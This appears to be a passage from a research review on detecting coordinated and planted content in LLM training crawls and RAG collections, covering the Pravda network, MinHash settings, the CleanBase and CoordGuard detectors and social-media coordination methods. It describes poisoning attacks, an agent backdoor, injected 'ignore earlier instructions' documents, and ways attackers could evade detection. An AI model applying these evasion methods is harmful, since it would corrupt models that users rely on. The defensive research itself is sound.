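The evidence about the Pravda network's aim is indirect. The network publishes millions of articles but has very few readers. SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, estimated that one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The Decoder also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on future AI. His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that Pravda's operators acted on it. The network has existed since 2014, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, so influencing chatbots can't have been its original purpose. A site with few readers may also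 have other uses. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets.

Alyukov and colleagues mainly dispute the effect of Pravda sites on chatbot answers. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2), with four runs in each of two cities. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and the chatbot used them to support the claim in only four of those.

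They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects with so little reliable information that poor sources dominate the search results. All 34 Pravda citations came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely covered claims produced none, whereas they argue that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions.

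The study's effective sample is smaller than its 416 answers. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, breaks the citations down by question and chatbot. Only five of the 52 combinations produced any Pravda citations. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, and Grok-2 produced the other six. On three questions, Copilot cited Pravda in all eight runs. The result may depend heavily on how one company's search tool ranked a few pages that spring.

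Data voids and grooming are also compatible explanations. An actor who publishes on every subject would have an effect first where little else has been written, even without targeting those subjects. Ridl argues along these lines that the findings don't contradict NewsGuard's, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as a possible target of grooming. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a fair argument about intent, but it doesn't show that the effect is harmless.

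For dataset builders, the more important limitation is that neither test examined training data. A chatbot with web search can retrieve and summarise pages it never saw in training. All four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested had web search, according to *Additional methodological details* (2025), another appendix to their study. A link to a Pravda article in an answer is therefore evidence about retrieval. The search provider can stop a domain from being retrieved by blocking it, whereas removing what a model learned in training may require retraining it.

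Press reports have blurred the distinction between data that chatbots retrieve and data they are trained on. NewsGuard's report describes infiltration of the data that chatbots retrieve, while Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the same findings as evidence about training data. Alyukov and colleagues treat their results as evidence against grooming in general, including grooming through training data, which their design couldn't test. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. It may have picked those claims up from other websites or in training, or made them up, so the results don't rule out grooming through training data.

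A more direct test would check whether a base model trained on crawls from 2025 completes sentences found only on Pravda sites. The network's machine translations might suit this test well because their wording is probably unusual. So far, Common Crawl is known to contain tens of thousands of Pravda pages, and some chatbots have cited the network, but nobody has shown that it changed what a model learned in training.

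Pravda's claims may also enter training data through other sites that paraphrase them. DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, found 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most were in Russian and Ukrainian, and only 133 were in English. A link doesn't prove that the page repeats a false claim, but if an editor has paraphrased one, blocking the Pravda domains won't keep it out of the training data, and the page will look like any other Wikipedia page.

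### Known sources and unknown campaigns

All four audits began with a list that somebody had compiled by other means.

| Audit | Starting point | Data searched |
|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | Domains of operations that earlier investigations had exposed | Common Crawl |
| *Anti-AI in the Wild* | Addresses disclosed by users, mainly on Reddit | Common Crawl and FineWeb |
| Li and colleagues | 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets | FineWeb and its multilingual version |
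| Waight and colleagues | About 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected | Chinese part of CulturaX, a dataset derived from Common Crawl |

A list works well for openly published sources. Li and colleagues found that state media made up between 0.19% and about 0.6% of English FineWeb pages, depending on the year, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, not from controlled outlets publishing more. A covert campaign's pages may likewise make up a larger share of what remains on a subject as reputable sites block crawlers.

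Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long sequences of words with known texts. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed the other 88%.

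This is the closest any audit came to finding coordinated text on domains nobody had listed, but it still required the original articles. Shared wording doesn't show who placed a copy or why. Chinese newspapers print some of these articles on government orders, but a blogger may copy one out of interest and a foreign newspaper may quote it. Like duplicate removal, the method would miss a campaign that paraphrased its message.

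*Anti-AI in the Wild* incidentally shows how incomplete a list of disclosed sites can be. The researchers also looked up two websites run by Iocaine's developer that none of the Reddit posts had disclosed. Common Crawl held 4,353 distinct generated documents from them, nearly eight times as many as from all the disclosed addresses together. The researchers left the two sites out of their main count because they didn't meet its selection rule. Their list therefore missed most of the output they knew about, even though the developer had made no effort to hide it.

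None of the audits discovered an unknown campaign from crawl data alone. Their counts are minimum figures for the sources they searched for and can't be used to estimate how much other planted content exists. The known cases are probably also unusual. Pravda came to researchers' attention partly because it publishes so much, and the makers of poisoning tools advertise them. An actor who put 300 pages on 150 ordinary domains and told nobody would not be on the lists of known sources. Looking up a listed domain takes one query to an index, but searching for that actor would mean comparing pages across the whole crawl, which takes much more computation.

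## Experiments that look for groups of similar documents

To find such a campaign, a dataset builder would have to group similar pages, a task called text clustering, and then decide which groups are suspicious. The simplest methods compare wording, and most builders already use one to remove duplicates. Newer methods compare meaning. Researchers have tested some of these on text planted in the document collections that chatbots search, and other researchers have used them to follow stories across thousands of news sites. There seems to be no published test on a pretraining dataset, the large body of text used for a model's main training.

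### Shared wording

Near-duplicate programs compare the overlapping word sequences of two pages. With five-word sequences, "the pump is quiet and cheap" contains two: "the pump is quiet and" and "pump is quiet and cheap". The usual measure of how alike two pages are is their Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that occur on both pages divided by the number that occur on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

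A crawl of 2.14 billion pages contains about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids this by giving each page a short signature. A hash function turns every sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each page. Among all the distinct sequences on two pages, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages have the same minimum exactly when that sequence occurs on both, so the chance of agreement is J, the share of these sequences that the pages have in common. The program repeats this with many hash functions to build the signature, and the share of minimums that agree estimates J. With the 64 functions used in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a Somali-language dataset, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 when the true similarity is 0.5.

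Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long. The program therefore divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* hashes and looks only for pages that agree on a whole band, which it can find by sorting. For two pages with similarity *s*, a single hash agrees with probability *s* and a whole band with probability *s^r*. The chance that none of the bands agree is (1 − *s^r*)*^b*, so the chance of at least one match is

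P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s^r*)*^b*

FineWeb's 14 groups of 8 hashes are bands in this sense. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off, but Penedo and colleagues decided for FineWeb that the improvement didn't justify computing 9,000 hashes per page. SomaliWeb uses 16 bands of 4, then calculates the exact similarity of each matching pair and accepts only pairs that score 0.8 or above. The table gives the chance of a match under each setting, calculated from the formula.

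| Similarity *s* | FineWeb (14 × 8) | RefinedWeb (450 × 20) | SomaliWeb (16 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.004% | practically 0% | 2.5% |

The 5% chance applies to each pair, and a campaign has many pairs. Suppose an actor writes one pump review and makes 150 versions of it, each with one word in 25 replaced at random. Any two versions would have a similarity of about 0.5. About 600 of the 11,175 pairs would match, so each version would match about eight others on average. FineWeb's program also joins matches into chains, so if A matches C and B matches C, all three count as duplicates. It would probably put nearly all 150 versions into one cluster.

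If the actor replaces one word in ten, the similarity falls to about 0.2 and the expected number of matches among all the pairs falls below one. FineWeb's program would then miss the campaign, although a person reading two versions side by side would notice the resemblance immediately. SomaliWeb's settings use three-word sequences, so a replaced word changes three sequences instead of five. The similarity would be about 0.36, and about a quarter of the pairs would match, but the exact check would then reject them all for being below 0.8. Someone who wanted to detect campaigns rather than delete copies could lower that limit and accept more chance matches.

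However, finding a cluster gives little evidence of what caused it. SomaliWeb's near-duplicate step found 82,679 clusters containing 196,575 documents, about 18% of the documents it examined. The average cluster had only 2.4 members. Small groups of matching pages are normal on the web. Penedo and colleagues point out that aggregators, mirrors and templates repeat the same content across domains.

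Duplicate removal deletes extra copies without checking how many unrelated domains they came from, though that number would help most in detecting coordination. Counting the registered domains in each cluster before deletion would add little work, since the program has already formed the clusters. The count would still need interpretation, because a news agency report in 40 newspapers would score as high as a campaign across 40 domains.

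### Shared meaning and CleanBase

A careful paraphrase shares few word sequences with the original, but it should have a similar embedding. Programs usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they have nothing in common.

Most experiments with planted text and embeddings concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot looks up documents in a collection and bases its answer on them. An attacker picks a question and plants several documents that lead the chatbot to a chosen wrong answer. The system retrieves only documents that resemble the question, so the planted documents tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) found that, for 896 of 900 attacked questions, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the legitimate documents retrieved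 with them.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, used this similarity to search a whole collection before anyone puts a question to it. That makes their detector the nearest equivalent to a check during dataset building. It has three steps:

1. It computes an embedding for every document and links each document to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. It takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their similarities, and keeps only those links, in the whole graph, that are more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.
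3. It searches for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all have links to one another, and flags every document in a clique.

When the researchers left out the second step, the detector flagged over 99% of honest documents, since almost any document forms a triangle with some of its neighbours. But the threshold is relative to the collection, so some links are likely to survive even in a collection with no planted documents. Two planted documents on a question can never form a clique, however similar they are.

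The researchers tested the detector on six collections and nine kinds of attack. The collections ranged from 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) to more than five million Wikipedia passages (FEVER). Another, Natural Questions (NQ), had 2.68 million documents. The researchers also ran two existing detectors, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which judge each document separately. The table shows the share of planted documents that each detector missed, averaged over the six collections.

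| Attack | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Context ignoring | 0.3% | 0.0% | 30.6% |
| Fake completion | 0.8% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| Combined | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Mixed | 2.0% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
| GASLITEing | 0.0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
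| Phantom | 16.5% | 29.4% | 99.2% |
| *Honest documents wrongly flagged* | *1.9%* | *27.9%* | *0.4%* |

The first five attacks are easy to detect. Each document is built from a stock sentence, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, filled in with the target question and the wrong answer. Documents for the same question are therefore nearly identical, and a near-duplicate program with loose settings might also catch many of them. The black-box PoisonedRAG attack is a fairer test of similarity in meaning because its documents don't need to contain an explicit instruction. DataSentinel missed nearly all of these documents, while CleanBase missed 5.7%. This is good evidence that comparing documents can reveal planted text that looks harmless on its own.

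In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retrieval model and tunes each document towards the question separately, without making the documents resemble each other. CleanBase missed about a third of these documents on average, but the rate varied widely between collections, as shown here for this attack.

| Collection | Documents | Planted documents missed | Honest documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
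| SciFact | 5,183 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 38.2% | 0.8% |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 72.6% | 1.8% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 23.8% | 4.0% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 66.0% | 3.4% |

In the three collections with millions of documents, the detector missed 54% on average and flagged 3.1% of honest documents. In the three small ones, it missed 14% and flagged 0.7%. All three large collections come from Wikipedia, so the difference may be due to subject matter rather than size. But a larger collection probably also has more honest documents on any given subject, and so more honest cliques. That would be a problem on a crawl, where even a rate of 1.9% would flag about 40 million honest pages.

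Precision is already low at the scale of NQ. The black-box attack targeted 100 questions with five documents each, and the detector found about 450 of the 500. It also flagged about 48,000 legitimate documents, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents were planted. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the collections are repetitive. The share of ordinary questions for which the system retrieved a correct source fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%. When they wrote questions about documents that one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged, retrieval of the right document fell further, from 93.8% to 85.0%. A dataset builder could probably tolerate the first loss, but might want to know what kinds of page account for the second.

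The paper also derives an upper limit on the false positive rate, but the limit is not much help in practice. It depends on how often two unrelated documents exceed the similarity threshold. For a collection the size of NQ, the limit is below 100% only if fewer than about two in a million such pairs exceed the threshold, but the researchers argue only that fewer than one in a hundred do.

Results also depend heavily on the embedding model. On NQ, the detector missed 9.6% of the black-box documents with its default model, which the test system also used for retrieval. It missed 41.6% with a close relative of that model and 92.6% with a third model, ANCE. A builder who chose a model without testing it on known campaigns could end up with a detector that misses most of the documents it is meant to find.

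### CoordGuard and the five retrieved passages

CoordGuard is a detector for a later stage, after a chatbot has retrieved a handful of passages. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, released in October 2026 for a conference the following year, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) had a language model write three passages for each question, all making the same false claim in different words. They mixed these with genuine passages and had the retrieval program choose the best five. The five included at least one planted passage for 94.1% of the questions and all three for 52.9%.

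The detector gives each pair of passages a weight, which is their cosine similarity multiplied by the lower of their two similarities to the question:

W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(q(i), q(j))

The second factor keeps a group of passages on an unrelated subject from standing out. The detector then links the pairs whose weight is well above the median of all ten pairs, measuring the distance in units of the typical deviation from that median. Passages joined by links form a group. If there are several groups, the detector picks one using a score, which is the product of the average similarity inside the group, the average similarity to the question, and a term that grows slowly with the group's size. It then deletes the chosen group, either always or only when the score exceeds a threshold set on honest questions.

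The main test used 1,000 questions from NQ, with four random variations of the retrieval step. Attack success is the share of questions answered with the attacker's claim, among those for which the system retrieved a planted passage. Clean accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.328 |
| ReliabilityRAG, which trusts the passages that agree | 0.512 | 0.216 |
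| CoordGuard, always deletes a group | 0.167 | 0.192 |
| CoordGuard with another embedding model, always deletes | 0.211 | 0.254 |
| The same, deletes only above a threshold | 0.331 | 0.315 |

Always deleting a group cuts attack success by more than two thirds, but it also loses over 40% of the correct answers. This mode barely distinguishes attacked questions from honest ones, deleting passages for 92% of the attacked questions and 90% of the honest ones. The threshold for a link is relative to the same ten pairs being tested, so some pair nearly always exceeds it.

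When there has been an attack, the detector usually deletes the right group. Attack success was 0.138 with the detector, compared with 0.469 when the same number of passages were deleted at random on the same questions. The usual search for outliers, which deletes passages unlike the rest, removed all the planted passages in only 17% of attacks, compared with 73% for deleting groups. Planted passages are typical of what the system retrieves for the question, and stand out only because they are too similar to each other.

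Methods that treat agreement as a sign of reliability therefore fail against a campaign. ReliabilityRAG gave the attacker's answer in 22.8% of cases when one of the five passages was planted, and in 59.1% when three were. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) instead describes a filter that drops documents clustered too tightly. When Li, Guo and Xu re-tested a version that split the passages into two clusters and kept the more consistent one, attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time. They say this version often kept the campaign's passages and discarded the honest ones, so the result may be weak evidence about the original filter.

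The researchers used AUC to measure how well the score separates attacked from honest questions. AUC is the chance that a random attacked question scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Across seven embedding models, it ranged from 0.657 to 0.740, or from 0.76 to 0.77 for only the questions where a group had formed. A threshold that caused deletions for 10% of honest questions did so for 51% of attacked ones.

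### Why honest pages cluster too

This weak separation is consistent with GuardRAG's 896 cases out of 900 because the two results come from different comparisons. GuardRAG compared planted documents with the honest documents for the same question, and the planted ones were nearly always the tighter group. CoordGuard's score has to be compared across questions, because someone running a detector doesn't know in advance which questions have been attacked. For many honest questions, the retrieved passages are just as close together as planted ones.

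Legitimate passages cluster when they are about the same person, event or fact. Li, Guo and Xu found that in 80% of the questions where the detector made answers worse, the correct answer came from a single source whose passages formed the deleted group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of these cases, so removing copies beforehand would not have solved the problem. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from different articles, clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

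News articles about the same event will have very similar embeddings even if every reporter wrote independently. When a factory burns down, for example, fifty local papers will mention the same town, company, time and number of injured, and many will quote the same fire chief. Reviews of a newly released pump would be similar for the same reason.

Embeddings also seem to capture the subject of a text better than its position on that subject. In one test, Li, Guo and Xu gave each of the three planted passages a different wrong answer. The group scores were slightly higher than when all three agreed (1.06 compared with 0.95), because the passages were still about the same subject. A review that praises a pump and one that condemns it would probably lie close together too. A cluster of pump reviews would therefore contain the campaign's reviews, honest praise and complaints, and its tightness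 alone wouldn't distinguish them.

The subject of a collection can make detection easier or harder. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an exploratory survey of five detection methods for RAG, gives the example of "bypass" and "injection". Such words are rare in a general collection, where they could help expose a planted document, but common in one about computer security. A crawl contains both kinds of material, so a single threshold for all subjects would probably work badly.

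### From a searched collection to a crawl

Graf and colleagues note that few studies have looked at attacks on pretraining datasets, so it is not surprising that tests of defences are missing too. Results from retrieval collections apply only partly to training datasets. An attacker on a RAG system has to make the documents resemble one question, which produces much of the similarity that the detectors rely on. Training documents don't have to be retrieved, so this requirement doesn't apply to them. The agent backdoor in the training experiments used documents on varied topics that shared only a trigger and a rule, and embeddings of whole documents might well scatter them across many clusters. Someone promoting a pump has less freedom, because every page has to be about the pump.

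Campaigns aimed at training data could be easier to detect than the RAG attacks because they are larger. The RAG attacks used three to five documents for each question, while the smallest campaign known to work in training had 250. If those 250 documents were as similar to each other as the ones in the CleanBase experiments, most should have several of the others among their ten nearest neighbours, and cliques would form easily. However, an actor who knows about either detector can deliberately make the documents less similar, which reduced detection in both papers.

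Text injected into other people's pages is harder to detect. A planted comment is usually a small part of the page, so an embedding of the whole page would mostly reflect the article above the comment. As a result, 250 pages with the same planted message could look like 250 pages on unrelated subjects. A detector would have to split each page into short passages and compare those, which multiplies the number of items to compare.

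Another problem with CoordGuard is that its score requires a question, which a dataset builder doesn't have. The builder could write questions about likely targets, such as brands, politicians and medicines, retrieve the best-matching pages from the crawl, and check each set for tight groups. This would take much less computation than clustering the whole crawl, but it would only find campaigns on subjects the builder had thought to ask about.

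Neither detector uses the domain of a document. The domain would have helped little in the CleanBase experiments, because the largest collections consist entirely of Wikipedia text. In a crawl, a builder could ignore every clique that comes from a single domain, which might remove many of the false alarms caused by shops and forums with repetitive pages. How many false alarms would remain is unknown. A builder could test this fairly directly by inserting groups of 250 documents into a saved crawl, spreading each group across many existing domains, and counting how many of these groups a detector finds and how many legitimate groups it also flags.

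### News stories across thousands of sites

Researchers tracking news stories have already clustered text by meaning across many independent websites. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023. A rating organisation had classed 2,061 of the sites as reliable, 1,012 as mixed and most of the remaining 1,003 as unreliable.

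They split the articles into 428 million passages of at most 100 words, since one article often covers several stories, and computed an embedding for each. They then grouped the passages with DP-Means, an algorithm that compares each passage with the centres of the existing clusters, adds it to the nearest cluster if they are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. DP-Means doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, which suits news because nobody knows how many stories there will be. *Specious Sites* (2023) had used the same approach on fewer sites, with daily updates. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) applied it to Russian media and Telegram in more than one language, so the approach may also be able to match a campaign's translations.

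Hanley and colleagues set the cosine similarity threshold at 0.5, the value that best matched human judgments of whether two articles covered the same story. To remove author biographies and standard page headers, they also discarded every cluster in which one website supplied half or more of the passages. Duplicate removal lacks this kind of domain count. The computation took 12 days on one graphics processor and left 146,212 stories. The researchers checked 30 of them and estimated that 99.3% of the passages were assigned to the right story.

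That figure shows that the clusters are coherent, but it doesn't show coordination. Reliable and unreliable sites shared 62.5% of the stories, as expected when both cover the same elections and court rulings. The researchers therefore ran a second model to judge whether each passage was for or against the people and things it mentioned. On some subjects the difference was clear. For example, 31.9% of articles from unreliable sites were against Ukraine, compared with 12.9% from reliable ones. A classifier given only these stances identified unreliable sites with 85.9% accuracy, though labeling every site "not unreliable" would already be about 75% accurate.

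The researchers used the order of publication to look for coordination. If one site repeatedly publishes the same stories soon after another, an algorithm called NETINF infers that the earlier site influences the later one and links them. The researchers applied it to 40,325 stories, mainly from unreliable and mixed sites, and divided the resulting network into groups of closely connected sites. Three of the groups they describe looked ordinary: one of 885 general news and tabloid sites, one of 492 local sites and one of 334 international sites.

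Another group contained 338 sites with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com, which appeared to be local newspapers. According to registration records, all of them used the same registrar, and the researchers identified a single operator, Metric Media LLC, which produces articles by algorithm and promotes right-wing views. The system grouped these sites without prior information that they were related. Of all the text clustering experiments, this comes closest to identifying websites run by the same operator from their content.

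This was still a much easier problem than finding a low-volume campaign in a crawl. The 338 sites were 8% of a list that other people had compiled, whereas 150 domains would be about one in 220,000 of the domains in the August 2026 crawl. The sites published regularly for months and largely repeated the same text, so a near-duplicate program that counted domains might have found them too. The method also needs a publication date for every article and many shared stories from every site. A domain with two pages about a pump provides at most two shared stories, and the crawl often doesn't record when either page appeared.

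## Tests on known social-media influence operations

Researchers who study social media compare what accounts have shared over months or years instead of comparing single texts. They can test their methods on real campaigns because Twitter (now X) removed many accounts that it attributed to influence operations, which are organised and often state-backed attempts to sway public debate, and published the accounts' posts. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) combines data from 26 of these operations with more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts, presumably ordinary accounts that had discussed similar subjects at the same time. Several of the tests below use this collection.

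### From shared items to groups of accounts

Most current methods follow a recipe from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that independent people behave somewhat independently, so a surprising likeness between two accounts is evidence of coordination. The recipe has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of item that coordinated accounts would probably share, such as links or images, and drop accounts with too few of them to compare.
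2. Connect each account to the items it shared.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. The result is a coordination network, in which a strong connection means a high similarity.
5. Delete the weak connections and treat accounts that are still connected as a group.

Items are usually weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times an account used an item by a factor that shrinks as more accounts use the item. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the factor ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. The cosine similarity of two accounts' lists of weights then measures how alike the accounts are.

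Suppose four accounts, A, B, C and D, all share the same big news story. A and B also share a pump review and a pump shop's discount page. Only B shares a weather forecast, only C a recipe and only D a football report. The news story gets a weight of ln 2 = 0.69, each pump link gets ln 3 = 1.10, and each link that only one account shared gets ln 5 = 1.61. The squares of A's weights add up to 2.89 and the squares of B's to 5.48. B shared all of A's links, so their similarity is 2.89 / √(2.89 × 5.48) = 0.73.

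| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| A and C, A and D | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| B and C, B and D | 0.35 | 0.12 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the unweighted version would group all four accounts because of a news story that everybody shared. The weighted version keeps only the connection between A and B. It can't show whether they share pump links because somebody is paying them, because they are interested in pumps, or for some other reason.

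Pacheco and colleagues ran into this problem with real accounts. The largest group they found on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. They also warn that share buttons on news sites make strangers post identical text. For these reasons, they recommend that a person check every group.

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tests the recipe using Twitter's lists of removed accounts. It builds a separate network for each of five traits, using about 49 million tweets by operation accounts from six countries, along with tweets by control accounts. The table gives the average AUC (0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation).

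| Trait that accounts share | AUC with cut-offs from earlier work | AUC with tuned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Reposts of the same posts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Quick reposts of the same accounts | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The cut-offs researchers had been using were barely better than guessing. Tuning them helped, but it requires knowing which accounts belong to the operation. Luceri and colleagues got better results by deleting accounts instead of connections. They kept accounts with high eigenvector centrality, meaning accounts that resemble many other central accounts. Also merging the five networks raised the AUC to 0.84.

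A classifier trained on labelled accounts reached 0.95, but a dataset builder has no labelled campaign domains to train one on. Trained classifiers may also perform worse on new campaigns. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that its classifier's performance fell on operations and legitimate communities that were not in its training data.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the same basic method to 4.5 million tweets and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs. This left 541 accounts in 11 groups of six or more. Many of the groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. In one, every account had posted the same sentence from a Quaker lobbying organisation's ceasefire campaign. The researchers judged 12 of the 191 posts that the groups promoted most to be misleading,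 and all 12 came from three groups. A dataset builder who deleted everything these groups wrote would mostly delete ordinary activism.

### Popular items and busy accounts

A fixed cut-off can wrongly flag busy accounts, because two people who each share hundreds of popular links will have many in common by chance. Pacheco and colleagues proposed using null models to correct for this but left that for future work. A null model describes how similar accounts would be if they acted independently, so researchers can check whether a pair is more similar than that.

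The null model in Silva and colleagues' paper keeps each account's number of shared items and each item's popularity, but assigns items to accounts at random. For each pair of accounts, the program draws 100,000 random similarities for accounts as active as those two. The p-value is, in effect, the share of draws at least as high as the pair's real similarity. In the data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9. Under this null model, the median similarity is about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 each.

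The paper also tests ways to combine evidence from reposts, hashtags and links. The simplest version keeps only the smallest of a pair's three p-values and judges each account by its most suspicious partner. Its AUC is 0.63 when averaged over the published results for nine operations. Multiplying the three p-values raises the average to 0.72, and also multiplying across all of an account's partners raises it to 0.75. Keeping only each pair's smallest p-value and multiplying across partners also gives 0.75, so combining a pair's three p-values adds little once the method counts all partners. The best version separated one Venezuelan operation from control accounts almost perfectly. On one Iranian operation its AUC was 0.34, meaning that control accounts tended to look more suspicious than the operation's own.

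These results apply only to active accounts. The method scored an account only if, for at least one kind of item, it had at least ten posts and ten different items, each used by at least ten accounts. About half of the operation accounts met these conditions, but only 3.5% of the control accounts did, so the method left more than 90% of all accounts unscored.

### A timing test on all 26 operations

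Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, look mainly at when accounts acted, which Silva and colleagues ignore. They consider seven types of action. Three are using hashtags, links and mentions, and the other four are replies and reposts, each matched either by the exact post or by the account that wrote it.

Suppose accounts A and B both share the pump review. The test averages the time from each account's action to the other's next action on the same link. It then replaces the real times with random ones 100 times and counts how often the random average is at least as short as the real one. If this never happens, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers combine the p-values of all the items that A and B share and convert the result into a score, −ln(*p*) − 1, which should average 0 for pairs of independent accounts. An operation's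 signal strength is the average score for pairs of its own accounts.

The result depends on how the program draws the random times, and the researchers tried four null models:

- *Uniform by action type* spreads the times evenly over the whole period in which anyone performed that type of action.
- *Uniform by account* spreads them evenly over the period in which the account itself was active.
- *Account activity* keeps the date of each action and draws a new hour from the account's habits on that day of the week. Two people who both post at breakfast then don't look coordinated for that reason alone.
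- *Item virality* draws times from the moments when anyone used the item. Two people who share a story while it is going viral then don't look coordinated either.

To extract a group, the researchers mainly used a spectral method, which looks for the strongest block of high scores in the table of all pairs. They measured success by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the operation's accounts that the method finds:

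F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3, for example, has an F1 of 0.4.

With the best null model, the new method had a median F1 of 0.40 over all operations and single types of action. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) had earlier benchmarked 20 methods on the same operations. The best of those, which looks for accounts using the same hashtags at about the same time, had a median of 0.39. The new method did best on reposts of the same post, with a median of 0.62, compared with 0.34 for the best earlier method that used reposts.

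These comparisons are slightly unfair in both directions. The 0.40 includes types of action that an operation hardly used, while the 0.39 is from the best of 20 methods and the 0.62 is from the best of 28 combinations of action type and null model. Both evaluations also relied on knowing which accounts belonged to the operation. The spectral method must be given the number of operation accounts to return, and the earlier benchmark scored clustering methods on whichever cluster best matched the operation. Someone searching for an unknown campaign would have neither the number nor the matching cluster, so performance in practice would probably be lower.

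The researchers also tried a search that doesn't require knowing the group's size in advance. It removes accounts one at a time and returns the densest group it finds. A group is dense if the scores between its members are high. They then shuffled the scores to check whether such a dense group could arise by chance. They did this for 199 datasets, some covering a single type of action and others pooled. The last two columns below show totals of their published counts for this search.

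| Null model | Median F1, spectral method | Datasets with a significantly dense group | Datasets where the group matched the operation better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform by action type | 0.36 | 181 of 199 | 127 of 199 |
| Uniform by account | 0.40 | 192 of 199 | 143 of 199 |
| Account activity | 0.24 | 190 of 199 | 112 of 199 |
| Item virality | 0.18 | 184 of 199 | 84 of 199 |

Over 90% of the datasets contained a significantly dense group, but often that group was not the operation. This is a serious problem for the usual practice of treating a tight cluster as a campaign. Community detection, a common way to extract groups, is no safer, because it divides any network into groups, even a random one.

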